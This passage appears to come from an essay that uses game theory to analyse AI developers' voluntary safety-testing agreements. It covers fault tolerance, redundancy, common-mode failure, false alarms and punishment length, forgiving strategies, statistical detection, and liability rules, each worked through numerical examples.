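An agreement can also be fault tolerant without being immune. Suppose a developer faces a penalty of more than 3 for skipping. Testing is then its best choice even if both rivals fail, so "all test" tolerates two faults. But a tester's payoff still falls from 4 to 0 when one rival fails, because no penalty can restore the shared gain. Eliaz makes a similar point about an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true valuation is the best policy whatever others do, but a bidder who overbids by mistake can still take the item from the buyer who values it most.

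An agreement is *(k, t)-robust* if it is *k*-resilient and *t*-immune. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) adds the requirement that the resilience must hold regardless of how up to *t* faulty parties behave. For *k* = 1, this added requirement is Eliaz's condition.

Many games have no robust equilibrium, but Halpern notes that a trusted third party, or mediator, can sometimes create one. The parties can replace the mediator by talking among themselves if there are more than 3*k* + 3*t* of them. Otherwise, they generally can't do so without knowing one another's payoffs. Guarding against one selfish party and one faulty party would therefore take seven parties, one more than signed the White House accord. But a mediator in this sense only receives messages and gives advice, so it could tell companies when to launch but couldn't make up for a test that was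 never run.

### When two tests out of three are enough

Now suppose that the developers receive the shared gain of 4 if at least two of the three test, and that a test costs 0.5 instead of 3. Launching still earns 3.

| | Both others test | One other tests | Neither other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| The developer skips | 7 | 3 | 3 |

"All test" is now 1-immune, since one failure leaves the other two with 6.5, as before. But it isn't an equilibrium, because a developer that is sure the other two will test saves 0.5 by skipping and loses nothing.

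Errors give it a reason to test. Its own test matters only when exactly one of the other two fails, which happens with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*) if each fails independently with probability *e*. Testing is worth its cost when

4 × 2*e*(1 − *e*) ≥ 0.5,

that is, when *e* is above about 6.7 per cent. (The condition fails again above 93.3 per cent, when the others almost never succeed.) If a rival has certainly failed and the other will certainly test, the case for testing is overwhelming, at 6.5 against 3.

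The low cost of testing is essential here. A developer's test can be decisive at most half the time, so errors could never justify a test that cost more than 2. To separate the effect of redundancy from the effect of a cheaper test, one can also set the cost at 0.5 in the weakest-link example and compare how much a developer gains by testing rather than skipping:

| Chance that each rival fails | All three tests needed | Two of three needed |
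|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.50 | −0.50 |
| 5% | 3.11 | −0.12 |
| 10% | 2.74 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.06 | 0.78 |

Errors weaken the incentive to test in the weakest-link agreement and strengthen it in the redundant one. The cheaper test makes the weakest-link agreement much more stable when errors are occasional, but the agreement still collapses if one developer is certain to fail, because a developer who tests then gets 2.5, while one who skips the test gets 3.

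At error rates below 6.7 per cent, the redundant agreement has a free-rider problem. Two developers test, the third relies on them, and none of the three gains by changing its choice. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a third test would raise the chance of getting the shared gain from 90 to 99 per cent. This would be worth about 1.1 to the three developers together, but only 0.36 to the third developer, which would give up 0.5 to run the test.

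Adding a spare can even reduce reliability. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) showed this for systems that depend on human effort, and the same can happen here. When developers make no mistakes and the shared gain requires two tests, two developers have an equilibrium in which both always test. If a third developer joins, there is an equilibrium in which each skips testing at random 6.7 per cent of the time, and the shared gain then fails to arrive about 1.3 per cent of the time.

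A penalty for skipping solves this if it exceeds 0.5. Skipping then yields less than 6.5 when both others test, less than 3 when one does and less than 2.5 when neither does. Testing is therefore the best choice whether none, one or two of the others fail, and a single failure does the others no harm. This penalty is far smaller than the penalty of 3 in the weakest-link example, and it also protects more because the redundancy preserves the shared gain.

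### One contractor for everyone

So far each developer's errors have been independent of the others'. Suppose instead that all three hire the same testing contractor, which uses one faulty method for everybody. Either all three tests work or all three fail, and a botched test costs as much as a good one.

In the original weakest-link example, with a test costing 3, the developers are better off with shared errors than with independent ones. Only one method has to work instead of three tests, so the condition becomes 4(1 − *e*) ≥ 3 and the limit on the error rate rises from 9.1 to 25 per cent. Adding more developers doesn't lower this limit, because they all depend on one contractor. In the redundant example, shared errors remove any reason to test unless there is a penalty. The other two tests either both work, in which case a third adds nothing, or both fail, in which case the third fails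 too.

At an error rate of 10 per cent, switching from independent to shared errors reverses the best choice in both examples:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three needed: chance of the shared gain if all test | 72.9% | 90% |
| All three needed: what a developer gains by testing | −0.08 | 0.60 |
| Two of three needed: chance of the shared gain if all test | 97.2% | 90% |
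| Two of three needed: what a developer gains by testing | 0.15 | −0.50 |

Errors can remove the incentive to test even when they are only partly shared. In the redundant example, the incentive disappears once the contractor's common fault accounts for a little more than a quarter of the 10 per cent error rate.

A shared contractor may still be a bad idea for weakest-link agreements. In the example, three botched tests are no worse for the developers than one, because they lose the 4 either way, but three may be worse for the public. Shared errors leave the average number of badly tested models unchanged but make them appear together. Most of the time no developer releases one, and occasionally every developer does, perhaps with the same undetected flaw.

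Engineers and security experts call the problem *common-mode failure*. Scott Sagan raised it in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. He argued that extra guards could make a plant less secure through common-mode errors, through shirking by guards who rely on their colleagues, and through overcompensation, when people take bigger risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three mechanisms, including common-mode error, though this is not evidence from real plants. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that such arguments are a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, but don't show that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.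 Likewise, a second safety test may still bring a substantial benefit, provided that it can catch mistakes the first one missed.

### Which safety benefits need every test

Whether an agreement is weakest-link or redundant depends on which benefit is considered. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on the total effort of the people involved, the smallest individual effort, or the largest.

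Keeping a particular dangerous capability out of public hands is probably a weakest-link benefit, like public trust in the industry, because a criminal needs only one model that has it. If five companies test carefully for biosecurity risks but a sixth releases a model with the capability, the first five companies' tests are not much help.

If the same trick gets past the safeguards on several companies' models, however, any of those companies might find it and warn the rest, so two or three competent searches may be enough. One competent effort may be enough to invent a better test. This redundancy exists only if the companies share what they find, because a company that keeps a discovery to itself protects only its own model.

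Other benefits are additive. If each tested model removes its own portion of the accident risk, a rival's failure does not change the value of the next test. Errors then do not affect the incentive to comply, which may already be too low. A real agreement is likely to produce a mixture of all these benefits, and I know of no measurement of the proportions for AI developers.

Redundancy inside each company can help even when the agreement between companies is weakest-link. The White House accord calls for both an internal team and an external auditor. Suppose that each check fails one time in five, and that a model is properly tested if either check works. If the errors are independent, both checks fail 4 per cent of the time. That is just under the 4.7 per cent limit for botched tests in the six-developer example, while the rate for either check alone is far above it. But if the checks fail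 together because engineers give the team and the auditor the same outdated version of the model, the failure rate is 20 per cent again.

### The objection that fault tolerance asks too much

Wong, Levy and colleagues argue in *Regret-freedom isn't free* that almost no useful arrangement can meet a standard as strict as (*k*, *t*)-robustness. They draw a comparison with car insurance, which most people consider reasonable to buy even though it can't be the best choice in every possible case, since an owner whose car is never stolen would have been better off without it.

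Their proof concerns computer networks in which sending a message uses resources. If the recipient turns out to have crashed, the sender would have done better not to send the message, so no robust equilibrium can involve communication. If it is known in advance which machines are faulty, but not what they will do, the only equilibria left are those that exclude those machines. Knowing how the faulty machines will behave, without knowing which ones they are, doesn't help if they crash at the start.

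*Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) defines weaker forms of immunity and robustness that consider only parties that stop working rather than behave bizarrely. Abraham and colleagues also let the analyst limit the kinds of deviation considered. Such limits would suit testing agreements, where the most common failure is presumably a missing or useless test, but they don't help in the weakest-link example, because a missing test destroys the shared gain.

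The impossibility result also assumes that a sender can't prove it sent its message, which needn't be true of safety tests. A developer may be able to prove that it hired an auditor and supplied the right model. Others can then penalise developers that skip the test. In the redundant example, a penalty above 0.5 makes the agreement robust to one failure even though tests are costly. The objection is strongest where nobody can verify compliance.

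Wong and colleagues propose that players act on their expectations instead, either by assigning probabilities to the possible faults or by preparing for the worst. The error limits of 13.4 and 6.7 per cent come from the probability approach. If one of the three developers may do anything and the other two mean to test, preparing for the worst favours skipping in the weakest-link example, where testing guarantees a developer a payoff of 0 and skipping guarantees 3. It favours testing in the redundant example, where testing guarantees 6.5 and skipping only 3, so a cautious developer tests even without a penalty.

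*BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki, 2024) bases an equilibrium concept on this kind of caution. It defines an equilibrium as *globally stable* if it holds for every number of faulty and selfish parties up to stated limits. In the redundant example, "all test" is not globally stable without a penalty, because a developer that knows nobody is faulty prefers to skip testing.

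They apply the concept to blockchains, shared ledgers in which several computers are supposed to verify each new batch of transactions. Checking takes work, so a selfish verifier would rather approve the batch unread and leave the checking to others. A fine for observed violations makes honest checking stable against small changes in the numbers of faulty and selfish verifiers. To make it globally stable, the designers also insert deliberate errors, which verifiers that don't check will miss.

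For AI testing, the equivalent might be to occasionally give auditors a model with a known hidden flaw. The penalty of 0.5 in the example assumes that every skipped test is detected. If others detect only one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 5 to have the same effect. Planted flaws could raise the detection rate.

Reynouard and colleagues also consider whether verifiers could discipline one another without fines by temporarily blocking the chain whenever someone shirks. They conclude that this arrangement would not last, because a faulty verifier could pose as a selfish one and trigger the punishment repeatedly.

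## Repeated agreements, false alarms and the length of punishment

The White House accord contains no fines, so its signatories can punish one another for a skipped test mainly by stopping their own testing. Game theorists call this a *trigger strategy*. A party complies until it sees a sign of a violation, then stops complying for a time or for good, even if the sign was a false alarm.

A new example shows how much false alarms can reduce the value of an agreement. Each round, every developer earns 2 if all comply. A developer that breaches the agreement while the others comply earns 3. If the developers have suspended the agreement, nobody tests and each earns 0, which represents what a developer would earn with no agreement. The discount factor is 0.9. If nobody ever made a mistake, the agreement would be worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + ... = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 to each developer.

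Now suppose that monitoring is imperfect. In every round, each compliant developer has a 2 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm, and a breach sets off an alarm only half the time. Everyone sees the same alarms. With *n* developers, the chance that a round passes without a false alarm is

*q* = 0.98ⁿ,

which is 94.1 per cent for three developers and 88.6 per cent for six. If the first alarm ends the agreement for good, its value *V* to each developer satisfies

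*V* = 2 + 0.9*qV*, so *V* = 2/(1 − 0.9*q*).

That gives 13.1 for three developers and 9.9 for six, or 65 and 49 per cent of the error-free value. No developer breaches the agreement in this calculation, but a false alarm ends it after about 17 rounds on average with three developers and 9 with six.

### How long a suspension has to be

The developers can keep more of the value by suspending the agreement for a fixed number of rounds, *T*, and then starting again. The value becomes

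*V* = 2/(1 − 0.9*q* − 0.9(1 − *q*)0.9ᵀ).

The suspension also has to be long enough to deter a breach, which gains a developer 1 straight away. A breach raises the chance of an alarm about that developer from 2 to 50 per cent. The extra 48 points matter only if no false alarm about another developer would have stopped the agreement anyway, and a suspension costs the difference between *V* now and *V* after *T* rounds. Complying is therefore the better choice if

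0.9 × 0.48 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − 0.9ᵀ)*V* ≥ 1.

| Length of suspension | Value, three developers | Expected loss from a breach | Value, six developers | Expected loss from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 19.0 (95%) | 0.79 | 18.1 (91%) | 0.71 |
| 2 rounds | 18.2 (91%) | 1.43 | 16.7 (84%) | 1.24 |
| 5 rounds | 16.4 (82%) | 2.79 | 14.1 (70%) | 2.25 |
| Permanent | 13.1 (65%) | 5.43 | 9.9 (49%) | 3.85 |

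A one-round suspension doesn't deter breaches, because a developer gains 1 from a breach and loses less than that on average. The values in that row can't be achieved, since they assume that developers comply. Two rounds are enough for both groups, and a longer suspension only increases the losses from false alarms. Even with two-round suspensions, the group of three developers spends about a tenth of all rounds in suspension, and the group of six spends nearly a fifth.

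Requiring stronger evidence of a breach can work better still. Suppose the developers ignore weaker signs, which lowers false alarms to 0.5 per cent and the chance of catching a breach to 30 per cent. A two-round suspension is then slightly too short to deter breaches, so it has to last three rounds. But suspensions happen so much less often that the agreement keeps 96 per cent of its value with three developers and 93 per cent with six. Real monitoring may not offer such a favourable trade-off between false alarms and detection.

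### Punishing when nobody has cheated

The theory of temporary breakdowns comes from the study of cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model firms that agree to limit their output to keep the price high. Each firm sees only the market price, not the others' output, and the price falls both when a rival overproduces and when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then resume the agreement. With the payoff from competing set to zero, Green and Porter's formula for the value of the agreement is the one used above.

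In this model, no firm ever cheats. Each firm knows its rivals' costs and incentives, so it can work out that they are complying. The firms punish one another when the price falls below the trigger, even though they all know that weak demand caused the fall.

Green and Porter explain why the firms can't overlook the low price, even though punishing it looks irrational. If they did overlook it, each firm could secretly overproduce without risk, and would do so. The firms could then no longer assume that no one had cheated when the price was low. In the three-developer example, dropping the suspension reduces the expected loss from a breach from 1.43 to zero, while the gain remains 1. Once the suspension has begun, no single firm has a reason to leave it, because competing is the best response when the others are competing.

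After each alarm, the three developers could draw lots to decide whether to pardon one another. They could grant pardons up to 32 per cent of the time without making a breach worthwhile, and six developers could do so up to 22 per cent of the time. They can't pardon every alarm they believe to be false, because in equilibrium they believe every alarm is false.

However, this argument overlooks that all the firms would gain by ending a suspension together, even though none gains by ending it on its own. At the start of a two-round suspension, the agreement is worth 14.7 to each of the three developers, and that value would return to 18.2 if they agreed to disregard the alarm. The accord's signatories have committed to meeting regularly, so they will have regular chances to agree to this. If everyone expects them to do so, the threat of suspension will not deter any of them.

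Green and Porter also showed that price wars can be part of how a successful cartel works. Economists had tended to take a sudden price war as a sign that a cartel was failing. In their numerical example, 2.5 per cent of normal weeks trigger a return to competition that lasts ten weeks, so a price war breaks out about once a year even though no member has cheated. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s. By the same reasoning, a pause in a testing agreement would not show that the agreement had failed, or even that anyone had broken it.

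It is unclear how far this applies to AI developers. The model requires a stable industry in which firms understand one another's incentives, which hardly describes the AI industry. It also assumes that firms can't punish one suspect without punishing everyone, and that they all watch the same noisy signal. Changing either of these two assumptions changes the results a great deal.

### Evidence that points to one developer

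The *folk theorem* is a family of results in game theory about which outcomes players can sustain in a repeated game. In the basic version, every player sees exactly what the others do. Players who are patient enough can then sustain any feasible set of payoffs that gives each of them more than it could secure on its own.

Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, extended this to players who see only a noisy public signal. Their central condition is that the signal can distinguish between deviations by different players. There must be some pattern of play in which, for any two players, no deviation by one changes the probabilities of the public outcomes in the same way as a deviation by the other. The blog post *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2005) separates this from the more basic requirement that the signal can distinguish between a single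 player's actions.

Suppose that the only public signal is whether an accident happens somewhere in the industry, and that a skipped test raises the chance of one by the same amount whoever skips it. An accident is evidence that someone skipped a test, but it doesn't indicate who. The developers can only respond by punishing everybody, which reduces their total payoff. If each developer has its own published audit result, a missing audit points to a particular company.

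With evidence like that, the developers can move value from the suspect to the others instead of destroying it. In the example, suppose a developer pays a fine to its rivals whenever an alarm points to it. A breach raises the chance of paying by 48 percentage points, so a fine of 2.1 is enough to cancel the gain of 1. False alarms still happen, but each developer receives as much in fines on average as it pays, so the agreement keeps its full value of 20. No court has to collect the money, because everyone would see a refusal to pay and the others could respond by ending the agreement, which is worth far more to the suspect than the fine. However, rivals now profit from false alarms, so nobody who receives a share of the fines should influence the evidence.

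If fines are impossible, excluding only the suspect works nearly as well. Withholding the agreement's benefits from the suspect for two rounds, while the others carry on as usual, deters a breach and keeps 97 per cent of the agreement's value, however many developers belong to it. This assumes that the others can keep the agreement working without the suspect, so it would fail in a weakest-link agreement.

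The theorem of Levine and colleagues guarantees less than it may seem to. It requires "sufficiently little discounting", and a developer that expects its next model to decide the race may not be patient enough. It proves that good equilibria exist, but not that players will reach them, and the equilibrium in which nobody ever tests also remains. It also covers only the case in which players become more patient while their number stays fixed.

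Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, also let group size vary, and found that large groups need much more patience or much better information. They compared sanctions against individuals with collective ones, such as price wars, and found that collective sanctions stop working as the group grows unless its members are implausibly patient. In the example, too, a two-round suspension deters breaches in groups of up to eleven developers, but with twenty-nine or more, even a permanent breakdown fails to deter them, because a false alarm will probably end the agreement soon whatever any one developer does.

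One of their examples is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-sanctioned cartel of more than 7,000 producers. It monitors sales strictly, searches the premises of members who break the rules and impounds their syrup. Sugaya and Wolitzky know of no evidence that any producer complies for fear of starting a price war.

Individual sanctions do not require constant monitoring of every member. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that random audits can sustain cooperation if the players are patient enough given how often each is audited. If a perfectly reliable auditor examines one of six developers at random each round, a developer that breaches has a one in six chance of being caught that round. A four-round exclusion is then enough to deter breaches, and no compliant developer suffers a false alarm. Six companies are not a large group by the standards of the theory, so the signatories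 of the accord might manage with collective sanctions, but they would lose more than they would under individual ones.

### When each developer sees different evidence

We have assumed so far that everyone sees the same alarms. Under the accord, however, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so rivals would have to piece the evidence together from other sources and may not all reach the same conclusion.

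Suppose that only developer B receives an alarm about developer A, and that errors in different developers' evidence are independent. If everyone is following the agreed rule, B can infer that A complied and that the alarm is false. B also has no reason to think that developer C has seen an alarm. So if complying was strictly B's best choice before the alarm, it still is, and B does not punish A. But B would reason the same way if a real breach had caused the alarm, so A can breach the agreement without fear of punishment.

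When alarms are public, this reasoning fails at the second step, because B knows that C has also seen the alarm and is about to stop testing.

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways theorists have dealt with private evidence. Players can tell one another what they have seen, receive private signals that are almost perfectly accurate, or use strategies that stay optimal whatever the others have seen. They can also review conduct over long periods and communicate through their actions. For AI developers, the practical remedy is probably the simplest one, to publish audit results so that everyone has the same evidence. Whether a company would report its own failures honestly depends on what it expects to happen afterwards.

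### Rules that recover from mistakes

Agreements between two parties allow a less drastic response than suspension, because each party can match what the other did. The best-known rule for this is *tit-for-tat*, under which a party complies in the first round and then does whatever the other party did in the previous round. It won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) point out in *Tit-for-tat or Win-stay, Lose-shift?* that tit-for-tat can't correct mistakes.

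Three other rules try to fix this:

- *Generous tit-for-tat* sometimes overlooks a violation, with a fixed probability.
- *Contrite tit-for-tat* keeps track of whether each party is in good or bad standing. A party that skips a test without provocation falls into bad standing and regains good standing by testing. It accepts one round of retaliation without hitting back, and the party that retaliates stays in good standing.
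- *Win-stay, lose-shift*, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last choice if that choice paid well and switches if it paid badly.

Suppose two developers, A and B, follow the same rule, and A accidentally misses a test in round 2. Payoffs are as before, with the addition that a developer loses 1 if it tests while its rival skips. Payoffs of 2 and 3 count as good, and 0 and −1 as bad.

| Round | Plain tit-for-tat | Contrite tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
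|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both test | Both test | Both test |
| 2 | A misses, B tests | A misses, B tests | A misses, B tests |
| 3 | A tests, B skips | A tests, B skips | Both skip |
| 4 | A skips, B tests | Both test | Both test |
| 5 | A tests, B skips | Both test | Both test |

Under plain tit-for-tat, B copies A's miss, A copies B's retaliation, and they take turns skipping until another error interrupts them. While they alternate, each averages 1 per round instead of 2. If the developer whose turn it is to test misses by accident, both skip in the same round and then keep copying each other's skips. When each developer misses 5 per cent of the tests it means to run, and never runs one by accident, two tit-for-tat players stop testing permanently after about 30 rounds on average.

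Under the contrite rule, A knows it was at fault, so it does not answer B's retaliation in round 3. Testing in that round restores A's standing and ends the dispute. With the same 5 per cent error rate, two contrite players average 1.81 per round in the long run, compared with 1.90 if they never retaliated. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift average 1.74. Generous tit-for-tat averages 1.73 if it overlooks one violation in three, and more if it overlooks more. But at a discount factor of 0.9, a rival gains by breaching if it can expect forgiveness more than 63 per cent of the time.

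Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared the three remedies using tournaments, simulations and theory. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors, and contrite tit-for-tat was even better at quickly restoring cooperation with players that had. They found that Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) was not robust, although Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, had reported its success in evolutionary simulations. In the example, a developer using Pavlov against one that never tests would test in every other round and average −0.5, while the other would average 1.5. Computer programs play these tournaments, and people in laboratory experiments may forgive more or less readily.

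Wu and Axelrod's comparison covers implementation errors, and false alarms change the ranking. In *The logic of contrition*, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) found that contrite tit-for-tat is much better than plain tit-for-tat at overcoming errors of implementation but remains vulnerable to errors of perception. Suppose that A runs its test and B wrongly believes that it didn't. B skips the next test and considers this justified. A knows that it did nothing wrong, so it treats B's skip as unprovoked and retaliates by skipping a test itself. B thinks that the matter is closed, so it treats A's skip as unprovoked too. Each is sure that the other started it, and they take turns punishing each other just as they would under plain tit-for-tat.

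Contrition works only if the developer at fault knows it is at fault. Generosity doesn't require establishing fault, so it ends disputes over both missed tests and mistaken accusations. If both are expected, a testing agreement therefore needs some generosity, or a neutral body that can tell everyone who is in good standing.

Under any of these rules, it is still possible that nobody ever tests. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) showed that when players make mistakes, a modified version of tit-for-tat can be evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few newcomers with a different rule can't displace it. But a rule of never cooperating can also be stable.

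With three developers, retaliation against one also affects the other. Suppose that each developer tests only if both of the others tested in the previous round, and A misses a test in round 2. In round 3, B and C skip in response while A tests. In round 4, all three skip, because A saw B and C skip, and B and C saw each other skip. None of them ever tests again. After the same error, two developers using tit-for-tat would keep taking turns testing.

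The contrite rule still works for three developers if everyone agrees on who missed the test. B and C skip in round 3, neither punishes the other for it, and all three test in round 4. But this punishment adds two more untested models, and with six developers it would add five. The public bears much of the risk from those models, and the payoffs in these examples don't count that risk to the public. A fine, or exclusion from shared information, would punish the same lapse without adding untested models.

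### Waiting for statistical evidence

All of these rules respond to a single missed test or alarm. The developers could instead watch one another's records over many rounds and act only when a record becomes hard to explain by chance. Capitaine and colleagues worked out this approach mathematically and compare it to the Athlete Biological Passport, in which anti-doping authorities track an athlete's blood values over time and impose sanctions once natural variation becomes an unlikely explanation.

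Their players meet in infinitely many rounds and agree that each will choose its actions with certain probabilities. Everyone sees the same record of actions, but not the probabilities actually used to choose them. After each round, the players test the hypothesis that each of them is still following the agreed probabilities. As soon as the test rejects this for any player, they all switch permanently to an equilibrium that is worse for them.

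This could apply to a testing agreement in which a compliant developer accidentally misses 5 per cent of its tests, everyone accepts that rate, and everyone can see which tests it missed. Applying it this way is an extrapolation, because the players in the model choose their probabilities deliberately.

One version of the test keeps a running score for each developer, starting at 1. After every round, the players use the developer's past record to estimate the probability of what it just did. They divide that estimate by the agreed probability and multiply the score by the result. The estimated probability of a miss starts at one half, and the agreed probability is 0.05, so missing the first test multiplies the score by 0.5/0.05 = 10. If the developer also misses the second test, the estimate has risen to two thirds, so the score is multiplied by 13.3 and reaches 133. Completed tests usually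 lower the score.

A compliant developer's score rarely gets high. If *N* developers punish when a score reaches *N*/γ, the chance that they ever punish anyone wrongly is at most γ, however long the agreement lasts. For three developers and a γ of 5 per cent, the threshold is 60. In the earlier example, where a single alarm ended the agreement, a wrongful breakdown was certain eventually.

The price of this protection is slow detection of partial breaches:

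| The developer's conduct | Round in which its score passes 60 |
|---|---|
| Misses every test | 2 |
| Misses every second test | 6 |
| Misses every fifth test | 45 |

A company that launches three models a year could therefore miss every fifth test for fifteen years before anyone acted. Capitaine and colleagues show that the expected time to detection is finite for any deviation above a chosen size, and that their rule can sustain almost any feasible payoffs above those of the punishment if the players are patient enough. The rule produces an approximate equilibrium, because small deviations may go unpunished and bring small gains. The players also have to care about the future for as long as detection takes. With payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, the condition in their theorem holds only if the expected time to detect any deviation that matters is no more than about nine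 rounds.

The proof covers only *stationary* deviations, in which a player changes its probabilities once and then keeps them. A developer could instead build up a good record first. After completing 20 tests in a row, it could skip the next six before a seventh skip triggered punishment. This is a serious weakness in a race, where a company may have the strongest reason to cheat at the end.

In the other version of the test, the players prevent this by dividing time into blocks of equal length and judging each block separately, so a good record from an earlier block doesn't help. This rule works against every kind of deviation, and it remains an approximate equilibrium from almost any point that play is likely to reach. But each new block brings another chance of error, so a wrongful permanent punishment is certain to happen eventually. Capitaine and colleagues note that it comes late enough,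 on average, to make little difference to discounted payoffs, though they concede that players who care about fairness or dislike risk may object.

The blocks also have to be extremely long. For three players with two possible actions and a tolerance of 0.1 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, the paper's formula gives about 1.2 million rounds per block. The proof probably uses longer blocks than necessary, but no plausible reduction would bring the length down to the number of models a company releases. The block test might suit automated checks that run thousands of times a day.

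## Care, disclosure and breaches disguised as errors

The calculations so far take the error rate as given, but a developer partly chooses it. The developer can pay a second engineer to check that the auditor has the right model, or start early enough to repeat a test that goes wrong. This care costs money, and much of the benefit goes to other companies.

In the original three-developer example, each developer gains 4 only if all three tests succeed. Suppose that a developer that spends nothing on care botches 12 per cent of its tests, and that every 0.2 it spends halves this rate. If the other two tests work, a botched test costs the developer 4 and the three developers together 12. The last two columns add the spending on care to the expected loss from errors:

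| Spending on care | Error rate | Cost to the developer | Cost to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.48 | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 3% | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 1.5% | 0.66 | 0.78 |

A developer that considers only its own costs spends 0.2, although the group does best if each member spends 0.4. Counting the risk to the public would justify spending more.

### Penalties for every failure or only for careless ones

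*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) compares accident law's two main ways of closing this gap. Under *strict liability*, a party pays for any harm it causes, while under the *negligence rule* it pays only if it took less care than a set standard. In the example, the penalty would be 8, the loss that a botched test causes the other two developers.

Both rules lead the developer to spend 0.4. Under strict liability, it bears the whole cost in the last column, which is lowest when it spends 0.4. Under a negligence rule with a standard of 0.4, meeting the standard costs it 0.52, while spending 0.2 and risking the penalty costs 0.92.

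The rules differ in how much they reduce a careful developer's payoff. If all three developers spend 0.4 on care, the agreement is worth 3.25 to each, compared with 3 for skipping the test. Strict liability reduces this by an average of 0.24, to 3.01, because even a careful developer fails 3 per cent of the time. A developer that had to spend 0.02 more than its rivals to be equally reliable would then do better to stay out of the agreement.

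If the penalties went to the other developers, like the fines in the earlier example, only those with above-average error rates would lose. But then a developer would no longer mind a rival's failure, and would have no reason to warn the rival about a known fault in the testing software. Shavell finds the same problem with accident victims who receive full compensation. The usual solution is to deny compensation to victims who were careless.

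The negligence rule spares careful developers but requires much more information than strict liability, under which an auditor needs to know only that the test failed and what harm followed. Under negligence, the auditor has to know how much care the developer took and how much would have been right. The standard can't include precautions the auditor can't observe, such as how attentively an engineer compared two version numbers. A careful developer also owes nothing for its remaining errors, which harm the others by 0.24 per launch, so it may launch too many models.

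*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the kind of auditor that could make such judgements. It would need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, no direct financial stake in the company, and a fee that doesn't depend on the result. Even so, it might go easy on a company in the hope of further work. The accord's signatories each hire their own auditor, and letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

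An auditor weakens the incentive to take care both when it faults careful developers and when it clears careless ones. Suppose it examines every developer, wrongly calls 10 per cent of the careful ones careless and wrongly clears 20 per cent of the careless ones. Carelessness then raises the chance of a penalty by 70 percentage points, instead of the 100 points it would if the auditor made no mistakes. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) point out that, in the standard theory, punishing the innocent weakens deterrence as much as acquitting the guilty.

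### A tolerance that developers can use up

Measurements of compliance are never exact, so most agreements need some tolerance. Suppose developers must run 100 hours of testing on each model. Because sessions overrun and logs have gaps, the measured hours vary around a developer's average with a standard deviation of 5. The other developers declare a violation if a review finds fewer than 90 hours.

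A developer that averages the full 100 hours still sets off an alarm 2.3 per cent of the time. The rate rises to 5 per cent if the developer averages 98.2 hours and to 16 per cent if it averages 95. A developer could therefore cut its testing by 5 per cent and pass about five reviews out of six.

Whether the developer gains from this depends on the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 4 and each of the last ten hours costs the developer 0.1 by delaying the launch. Its best choice is then to average 97.6 hours, which saves 0.24 per test and adds only 0.16 in expected penalties.

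Now suppose the others, worried about false alarms, lower the limit to 85 hours. If the developer kept averaging 100 hours, it would set off an alarm about once in 740 reviews. But it now does best to use up all the extra tolerance by cutting its average to 92.6 hours, so it sets off alarms 6.4 per cent of the time, as often as before. To keep the average at 100, the others could raise the limit to 92.4 hours or the penalty to about 9.3, but either change would increase the penalty a complying developer can expect from false alarms.

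Repeated measurement offers a better way out. Random highs and lows largely cancel out in an average over several reviews, while a steady shortfall remains. The standard deviation of an average of *n* independent reviews is 5/√*n*, so the limit can move closer to 100 without causing more false alarms. In every row of the table, the chance of a false alarm for a fully compliant developer is 2.3 per cent:

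| Reviews averaged | Limit in hours | Chance of an alarm at 98.2 hours | Chance of an alarm at 95 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 5% | 16% |
| 10 | 96.8 | 19% | 88% |
| 25 | 98 | 42% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 99 | 95% | nearly 100% |

A company that releases three models a year would need more than eight years to produce 25 reviews. Checking each test against several independent records would reduce only the part of the variation that comes from the records. Averaging also doesn't correct a consistent measurement fault. If a log always leaves out two hours, a developer that runs the full 100 hours will almost certainly fail the 100-review check.

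Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could predict nuclear yields precisely, so they agreed on a tolerance for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. According to the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not be violations, but either side could ask for consultations about them. The understanding was initially oral, and Iklé complained in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that he had learned of it only two months earlier. A fixed allowance like this gives each side a reason to use it up on purpose every year. The right to consultations helps a little, because a side that breaches the limit on purpose may need a new excuse each time.

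### When a developer reports its own failure

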